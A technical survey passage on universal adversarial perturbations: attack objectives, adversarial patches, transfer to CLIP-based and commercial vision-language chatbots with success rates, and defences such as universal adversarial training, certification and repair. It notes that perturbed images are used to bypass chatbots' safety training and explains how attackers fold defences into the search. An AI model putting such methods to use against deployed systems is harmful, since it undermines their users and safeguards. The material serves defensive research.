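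Those textures each belong to one object, so the average covers views but not different turtles. The search of Akhtar and colleagues averages over different ostriches but not over views. An attacker who wants both can draw an image and a transformation at every step:

max over p of E over x, τ of log P(t | τ(x + p))

The loop stays the same, but the distribution is wider, so a perturbation of the same size usually loses some of its effect on the unchanged images.

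Random transformations can also help a perturbation transfer to other models. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* uses rotations of up to 5°, shifts and changes of scale of up to 5%, mirror images, and three blanked-out rectangles per image. Without them, the ImageNet success rates fell as follows:

| Model under attack | With transformations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 77.6% | 2.4% |
| VGG | 65.8% | 0.4% |
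| MobileNet | 85.2% | 11.5% |
| ViT | 63.5% | 6.5% |

The test images weren't rotated or cropped in this way, so the perturbation didn't need to withstand such changes. A likely explanation is that the transformations kept the search from exploiting details specific to CLIP. For example, CLIP's encoder cuts every image into a fixed grid of squares, and there's no reason to expect a pattern that depends on the grid's exact position to work on a network without one.

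### Patches in plain view

Brown, Mané and colleagues dropped the requirement that the perturbation be hard to see. Their *Adversarial Patch* (2017) replaces a small area of the picture completely and leaves the rest alone. The search averages over photographs, positions and transformations:

max over p of E over x, l, τ of log P(t | A(p, x, l, τ))

Here A rotates and scales the patch p according to the transformation τ, then pastes it into the photograph x at location l. The patch is a targeted universal perturbation with a different limit, since it can change the pixels in its area to any colour but must leave the rest of the photograph unchanged.

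In "Adversarial Patch", Brown et al. trained patches on five ImageNet networks together, and also trained on four of them to test transfer to the fifth. In their best-known demonstration, VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed sticker of a patch targeting "toaster" next to the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. This demonstration shows that the attack can work with a printed patch, but a single scene can't establish how often it does.

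A patch that covers a tenth of a 224 by 224 image is about 71 pixels wide and contains roughly 15,000 pixel values. If it changes each value by 100 on average, its ℓ2 length is at least 12,000, nearly three times the bound of 4,500 that Akhtar and colleagues used. The larger change makes the patch easier to print and photograph, because small errors in colour matter less. The attacker also needs less control, since a sticker only has to be somewhere in the scene, while a faint pattern over the whole picture requires control of the image file or of everything the camera sees.

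### Printed images and live video

Akhtar and colleagues tried their perturbations with real cameras in two demonstrations, and reported no success rate for either. In the first, described in the supplement to their 2019 preprint, they enlarged perturbed ImageNet photographs to A4 size, printed them on an ordinary office colour printer, and held them up to a laptop webcam. VGG-16 classified the live video. The perturbations had an ℓ∞ bound of 15, and the search had not included rotations or lighting changes. They describe the attack as reasonably effective, even when they rotated the prints slightly.

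They chose images on which the perturbation was easier to see, because the webcam had to pick it up. The demonstration therefore doesn't show how well a typical perturbation would work. They say that multiplying fainter perturbations by a constant works well, but this also takes them beyond the bound of 15.

The camera's distance from the print may also have helped the attack. A square print on A4 paper is at most 21 centimetres wide, so each of the 224 pixels across it covers at most about 0.9 millimetres. The researchers cropped a 720 by 720 pixel square from the video. If the print filled that square, each printed pixel would cover about three camera pixels in each direction, enough to preserve fine detail. From four times as far away, it would cover less than one, and neighbouring values would blend together.

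Akhtar and colleagues also scanned some prints and cropped the scans before classifying them, much as Kurakin and colleagues had done. All of these attacks succeeded, but Akhtar and colleagues don't say how many images they used, and they considered the test too easy to report in detail. A flat, evenly lit and neatly cropped scan avoids most of the difficulties a camera introduces.

The second demonstration used live video from a mobile phone. Akhtar and colleagues added the same perturbation to every frame, with "coffee mug" as the source class and "ping-pong ball" as the target. They show VGG-16's confidence at every fiftieth frame of a randomly chosen clip and report that the perturbation fooled the model on all frames.

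In this test, software added the perturbation to each frame after the phone had recorded it, so the perturbation reached the model exactly as computed. The pattern stayed the same while the mug's appearance changed with the phone's movement. The result is therefore better evidence of generalisation to new images than of transfer to new viewing conditions. The effective sample is also small, because the frames of a clip are similar views of the same mug. A proper test of either demonstration would use many objects and several distances, angles and lamps, and count the successes in each condition.

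### From a class to a caption, an embedding or an answer

A vision-language model takes both images and text, and it has no fixed list of classes from which an attacker can pick a target. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training brings the embeddings of an image and its caption close together. To classify an image, a user writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a hen", and picks the description whose embedding is most similar to the image's.

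The simplest replacement for the target class is therefore a caption. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, look for a perturbation p that maximises

E over x of sim( f_I(x + p), f_T(c) )

where f_I and f_T are the image and text encoders, c is the caption the attacker wants, and sim measures how similar two embeddings are. This formula rewards closeness to the target caption but doesn't penalise closeness to others. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* adds the names of the other classes and turns all the similarities into probabilities with softmax, which brings back the cross-entropy of an ordinary classifier. Without those other names, its ImageNet success rates fell from 63–85% to 14–25%.

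The search also matches the change that the perturbation makes in an image's embedding, rather than the embedding itself, to the difference between the text embeddings of the target class and the image's true class. If all the images in the sample have a slight blue tint, the tint affects the embedding both before and after the perturbation, so its effect mostly cancels.

The target can also be the embedding of another image, as in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, which allows targets that are hard to describe in words. The search gives more weight to the parts of the perturbed image that already resemble the target, because a perturbation shared by all images can't depend on details that only some of them contain.

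The third option is an answer, whose log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, each given the image, the question and the words before it. The distribution then has to include questions as well as images, since a perturbation that makes a model answer "a cat" to "What is this?" may fail when the user asks about the colour of the background. Attacks on the image encoder avoid part of this problem because in many models the encoder processes the image separately from the question, so the altered embedding is the same whatever the user asks. The answer still depends on both the embedding and the question. Some studies also use perturbed images to try to bypass chatbots' safety training.

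Many open vision-language models contain a CLIP encoder, which makes them natural targets for a perturbation computed on CLIP. Huang and colleagues tested this on captioning and questions about images, as well as on classification and retrieval. They average over collections of 16, 32 or 64 encoders, with an ℓ∞ bound of 12. Running all of them at every step would take too much computation, so each step uses a quarter of the collection. The selection favours encoders that the current perturbation fools least, and adds a bonus for those it has rarely used:

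score of encoder i = Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is a running average of the loss on that encoder, nᵢ is the number of times the search has selected it, and n is the total number of selections. Transfer improved as the collection grew, which is consistent with the simple model of shared and private directions. According to Huang and colleagues, the selection rule wasn't the main reason for the improvement. The variety of encoders probably matters more than the order in which the search uses them. But success on a model with a CLIP encoder is transfer between closely related models, so it is weaker evidence of transfer to models with a different kind of vision system.

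### Results on closed models

Commercial models are a harder test because the attacker can't see their weights and often doesn't know their design. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* reports tests on three of them, with "hen" as the target and an ℓ∞ bound of 16. The researchers uploaded perturbed ImageNet photographs, asked each model to classify the image concisely, and sorted the answers:

| What the answer named | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
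|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 52% | 34% | 16% |
| The true object and the target | 28% | 30% | 38% |
| Something else | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Both, with the target as an unnatural overlay | 0% | 10% | 24% |
| Only the true object | 16% | 20% | 18% |

The reported success rates of 80%, 64% and 54% combine the first two rows. Whether the second row should count depends on the attacker's purpose. An answer that mentions both a monkey and a hen might confuse a search index, but a person reading it would still learn about the monkey. If only answers that name the target alone are counted, the rate on GPT-4o is 16%.

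The paper reports a sample of 100 images, but every percentage in the table is even, as a sample of 50 images per model would produce. If so, the 54% for GPT-4o has a standard error of about seven points, and the ten-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4 could be due to chance. The test also used only one target and one prompt, so it doesn't show how the rates would change with other questions.

Image search services were also vulnerable, with success rates of 84% on Baidu, 79% on JD, 68% on Taobao and 53% on Google. These rates count results that only resembled the target or came from a similar category as successes. The paper suggests that Baidu's system may be closer to CLIP than the other services' systems are.

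Four earlier attacks all transferred to ordinary ImageNet classifiers, but their success rates on the same chatbots were only 1% to 11%. CleanSheet, the universal one among them, reached 5% on Claude 3.5, 4% on GPT-4 and 11% on GPT-4o. Success on a range of ImageNet networks is therefore a poor guide to success on a commercial model. A method that aligns embeddings with one particular encoder worked on two open systems that use a similar encoder, but not on GPT-4 or the image generator DALL·E 3.

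*Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* describes a more flexible attack from early 2026, again with an ℓ∞ bound of 16. The paper scores the attack by comparing the model's responses to the perturbed image and the target image, either with another language model or by checking for keywords. On images not used in the search for the perturbation, the attack's success rate was higher than that of the best earlier universal method, by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 on Gemini 2.0.

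The attack uses fewer than 20 source images per target. With so few, the search easily overfits to them, so it starts from a pattern learned on many other targets. Fifty steps from this starting point did about as well as, or better than, 300 steps from scratch.

All of these closed models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them. GPT-4o detected more overlays than Claude 3.5, which suggests that models can differ a lot in whether they detect the pattern, so the success rates don't apply to the newer models.

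## Defences against a single shared perturbation

Stopping a universal attack is easier than stopping image-specific ones, because the attacker has to commit to one pattern p before seeing the images. The defender's objective is therefore

min over θ of max over p of E[ L(θ, x + p, y) ], where ‖p‖ ≤ η

Mądry and colleagues' objective takes the maximum inside the average, so each image gets its own worst perturbation. A network that withstands perturbations tailored to each image also withstands shared ones of the same size, but the reverse doesn't hold. Shafahi and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 network that classified 91.8% of test images correctly under their strongest shared perturbation but only 17.21% under tailored ones.

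This difference matters most for large perturbations. When Shafahi and colleagues wrote their paper, no ImageNet network could resist untargeted perturbations tailored to each image at a bound of 10, the usual bound for shared perturbations, but a defender could still hope to resist shared ones.

### Universal adversarial training

Early defences trained the network on images that contained universal perturbations from a fixed, precomputed collection. According to Mummadi and colleagues, this helped only slightly, probably because the network overfitted to that collection. The attacker could then compute a new perturbation.

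Shafahi and colleagues instead let the perturbation change throughout training. They keep a single perturbation δ and make two updates for each batch:

1. Add δ to every image and take a gradient step on the weights that lowers the average loss.
2. Take a gradient step on δ that raises the average loss, then project δ into the norm bound.

Each step on δ uses the sign of the gradient and is as large as the bound. If the bound is 8 and δ starts at zero, every entry of δ is always −8, 0 or 8, and two batches are enough to reverse δ completely. This probably helps δ keep up with the changing weights. Mummadi and colleagues doubted that such an incremental update could do so.

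The two updates need separate backward passes, so training takes about twice as long as usual. A cheaper version takes both gradients from the same backward pass and updates the weights and δ simultaneously, at almost no extra cost. On CIFAR10, with an ℓ∞ bound of 8, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under a universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
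| Tailored perturbations, one step | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Tailored perturbations, seven steps | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| One perturbation, alternating updates | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| One perturbation, simultaneous updates | 93.5% | 86.1% |

Training on tailored perturbations with seven steps needed about four times as much computation as the alternating method and lost more accuracy on normal images.

AlexNet lost more accuracy on normal ImageNet images. With a bound of 10, alternating updates raised its accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 42.0% but lowered its accuracy on normal images from 56.4% to 49.5%. Simultaneous updates reached only 28.3% under attack. A larger network, ResNet-101, did much better with universal training and correctly classified 74.43% of attacked images, compared with 7.23% after ordinary training.

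Shafahi and colleagues computed new perturbations against each hardened network, so these results cover an attacker who has the final weights. All the attacks were untargeted.

### One perturbation per group of images

Mummadi and colleagues judged that finding a new universal perturbation at every training step would take too much computation, since a perturbation that works on unseen images requires a large sample. Their method, shared adversarial training, uses one perturbation for each group of images in a batch, as in their comparison of tailored and universal attacks. Their best CIFAR10 setting splits a batch of 128 images into two groups of 64. A perturbation that overfits to its group is only harder for the network to withstand, so overfitting is not a problem here.

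An epoch takes 189 seconds on CIFAR10, the same as with tailored perturbations. Two earlier defences against universal perturbations took 3,118 and 3,840 seconds.

The training loss is a weighted average of the loss on perturbed and normal images. By varying the weight and the norm bound, Mummadi and colleagues measured how much accuracy each level of robustness costs. They define robustness as the smallest ℓ∞ size at which they could find a universal perturbation that makes the network misclassify 75% of images:

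| Dataset and training | Accuracy on normal images | Smallest successful perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ordinary | 93.25% | 14.9 |
| CIFAR10, shared, no loss of accuracy | about 93% | 22.7 |
| CIFAR10, shared, some loss | 90% | 44.1 |
| 200 ImageNet classes, ordinary | 77.57% | 8.4 |
| 200 ImageNet classes, shared, no loss of accuracy | about 78% | 15.0 |
| 200 ImageNet classes, shared, some loss | 72.74% | 25.6 |

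Giving up three to five points of accuracy forces the attacker to use a perturbation about three times as large, which makes it easy to see. Training on tailored perturbations also worked surprisingly well on CIFAR10, where the smallest successful size was only about 5 lower at the same accuracy. These sizes are again upper limits.

These classification results are untargeted, but the street-scene experiments also cover targeted attacks. Mummadi and colleagues compared two hardened networks with similar performance on normal images, slightly below that of the original. The smallest successful perturbations were:

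| Training | Tailored, targeted | Universal, targeted | Universal, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | just under 3 | 19.9 | 8.5 |
| One perturbation per image | 11 | 62.5 | 25 |
| One perturbation per five images | 5.9 | 111.7 | 47.8 |

The training perturbations were untargeted, yet they also protected the network from targeted attacks. Sharing each perturbation across images made the network more robust to universal attacks but less robust to attacks tailored to a single image. One reason may be that shared perturbations harm normal performance less, so the network trained on them could use a bound of 30 instead of 8. Another, suggested by Mummadi and colleagues, is that a shared perturbation mostly adds structure to an image, so the network doesn't learn to cope with perturbations that erase structure.

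Average accuracy over all classes may hide a weakness in one of them. A perturbation that fooled a network on every ostrich photograph and no others would lower its overall ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.1 points, so preventing it would gain little under either training method. The perturbations of Akhtar and colleagues also affect about 30% of other images, so ignoring them would hurt overall accuracy more. A defender who cares about one class should include perturbations computed for that class in training and report accuracy on that class separately.

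### Proving that no shared perturbation works

A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is safe, because a better search might succeed. Certification instead tries to prove a statement about every perturbation within the bound, for example that none of them fools the network on more than six of ten given images.

The simplest way to certify a network against a shared perturbation is to check each image separately and count those for which no perturbation fools the network. This count can be too low, because two images may each have a perturbation that fools the network while no single perturbation works on both. The count then includes neither image, even though the network classifies at least one of them correctly under any shared perturbation.

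The joint method of Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, starts from linear lower bounds on each image's margin, the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. Suppose the perturbation is a single number p between −1 and 1, and the margins of two images are at least

0.5 + p and 0.5 − p

Each bound can fall to −0.5, so neither image is safe by itself. But the two bounds add up to 1 for any p, so at least one margin is 0.5 or more.

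For more images and pixels, the method gives each image a weight λᵢ of zero or more, with the weights adding up to one, and computes

G = Σᵢ λᵢ aᵢ − η Σⱼ | Σᵢ λᵢ Lᵢⱼ |

Here aᵢ is the lower bound for image i without a perturbation, Lᵢⱼ is the rate at which that bound changes with pixel j, and η is the ℓ∞ limit. If G is positive for some choice of weights, no perturbation can fool the network on all the images at once. In the example, weights of one half give G = 0.5, because the opposite slopes cancel inside the absolute value. Putting all the weight on one image gives G = −0.5, because nothing cancels.

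The linear bounds depend on how the method approximates each ReLU unit. Banerjee and Singh adjust these approximations for several images together, so that the bounds are tight where it matters for a shared perturbation. An integer program then combines the bounds to find how many images are guaranteed to stay correctly classified.

They tested sets of 20 MNIST or ten CIFAR10 images and repeated each test ten times. The table gives the average share of images that must stay correct. The middle method requires the images to share a perturbation but approximates the network separately for each one:

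| Dataset and training | ℓ∞ bound in grey levels | Separate images | Shared perturbation only | Joint approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 20 | 38.5% | 48.0% | 54.0% |
| MNIST, robust | 38 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR10, ordinary | 1 | 52.0% | 55.0% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR10, robust | 6 | 17.0% | 17.0% | 39.0% |

The two robust networks had the largest gains on their datasets. In the last row, the joint method proves that no perturbation of up to 6 grey levels makes the network wrong on more than 61% of a set, on average, while separate certificates only guarantee a limit of 83%. The extra precision takes little time, about seven seconds for ten images.

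Averages over small random sets give a cautious estimate for the whole distribution, because the worst perturbation can differ from set to set, while a universal attacker has to use the same one on every image. But with only ten sets per test, the averages have a sizeable sampling error.

These certificates are for untargeted attacks, but they also limit targeted ones, since an image that keeps its correct label can't have the target label. A certificate for a specific target could be tighter because it would only have to rule out one wrong label.

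### Training for a certificate

A network may resist every known attack and still be almost impossible to certify. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) addresses this with a method called CITRUS. It computes a perturbation tailored to each image in a batch, then trains the network on each image with small regions around the other images' perturbations. It leaves out the image's own perturbation because one that works on only a single image is no threat as a universal attack.

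Xu and Singh measured certified accuracy on CIFAR10 with a bound of 8, using sets of five images:

| Training | Accuracy on normal images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored perturbations | 87.25% | 0.0% |
| Universal adversarial training | 94.28% | 0.87% |
| SABR, certified training for single images | 52.38% | 41.57% |
| CITRUS | 63.12% | 39.88% |
| CITRUS with each image's own perturbation | 50.24% | 40.06% |

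Leaving out the image's own perturbation raised accuracy on normal images by almost 13 points and barely reduced certified accuracy. CITRUS still misclassifies more than a third of them, compared with about 6% after universal adversarial training.

Shafahi and colleagues' version of that training with the same normal accuracy, 94.28%, still classified 91.6% of images correctly under attack. The true worst-case accuracy lies somewhere between that figure and the certified 0.87%. The certified figure may be far too low because the verifier's approximations are loose and because five images are easier to fool together than a whole distribution.

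A verifier can tighten its approximations by splitting on the sign of a ReLU unit's input and proving each case separately, because the unit is exactly linear in each case. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, credit an earlier system, RABBit, with applying this idea to universal perturbations. Their own method splits on the difference between a unit's inputs in two runs of the network. They tested it on a related property, that similar inputs always give similar outputs, so it's unclear how much it would help against universal perturbations.

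Fukuda and colleagues still describe this kind of verification as much underexplored, and the networks it has been applied to are small. Banerjee and Singh say that their method doesn't scale to ImageNet, so it can't yet certify the networks that Akhtar and colleagues attacked.

### Detecting or removing the pattern

Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and checks or cleans its input. Akhtar, Liu and Mian trained a network to detect universal perturbations and correct for them before the image reaches the classifier. Ruan and Dai proposed extra "shadow" classifiers that identify perturbed images so that the system can reject them. Mummadi and colleagues object that both methods slow classification and rely on the attacker not knowing about the defence.

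An attacker who does know can include the defence in the search. If R is the network that cleans the image, the objective becomes

max over p of E[ log P(t | R(x + p)) ]

The gradient passes back through R as it would through any other layers, so the search procedure stays the same. To get past a detector, the attacker can add a penalty for images the detector flags. Shafahi and colleagues cite evidence that informed attackers easily defeat such defences, but that evidence comes from image-specific attacks. A universal attacker has less freedom, since one pattern has to fool both the classifier and the defence on most images. This may make the attack harder, but it doesn't imply that the attack will fail.

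A shared perturbation, unlike tailored ones, repeats the same change in every image, so a defender can look for it by averaging many images. If a pixel's value varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 60, its average over 400 photographs has a standard error of 3. A repeated change of 15 would therefore stand out to a defender who knows the pixel's normal average. The defender would need many perturbed images from the same source, and an attacker could make the pattern harder to find by switching between several perturbations.

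### Repairing a trained network

A more recent defence also uses a trace that the perturbation leaves, but uses it to retrain the classifier. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) turns a layer's activations into probabilities with softmax and computes their entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ. The entropy is 1.39 for four equally active units, but 0.17 if one unit has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. In the deep layers of the tested networks, targeted universal perturbations made the entropy abnormally low, which suggests that a few features dominate the prediction. This fits the earlier finding by Zhang and colleagues that the photograph acts like noise beside the perturbation.

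Their method searches for small changes to normal images that lower this entropy, then trains the network to classify the changed images correctly. It doesn't need to know the target class or compute any universal perturbations, and it uses at most 5% of the training data. The repair took an average of 19 minutes per network. For three ImageNet networks and the average over all seven networks tested, the results were:

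| Network | Given the target label, before | Given the target label, after | Correct under attack, after | Correct on normal images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71.4% | 0.2% | 61.7% | 71% |
| VGG-19 | 70.1% | 7.7% | 43.1% | 66% |
| GoogLeNet | 58.4% | 0.4% | 54.9% | 66% |
| Average of seven | 79.4% | 2.8% | 69.3% | 80% |

Sun and colleagues note that earlier defences mainly addressed untargeted attacks, so these targeted results fill a gap. But on VGG-19, the perturbation still lowers accuracy by about 23 points after the repair, although fewer than 8% of images get the target label. At least 15 of those points must therefore come from images given other wrong labels, so the perturbation still does damage as an untargeted attack.

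Testing the repair against an informed attacker would require computing new perturbations on the repaired weights. A stronger test would also reward the attacker for keeping each layer's entropy near its normal level. The perturbation would then have to produce the target label without the change in entropy that the repair relies on.
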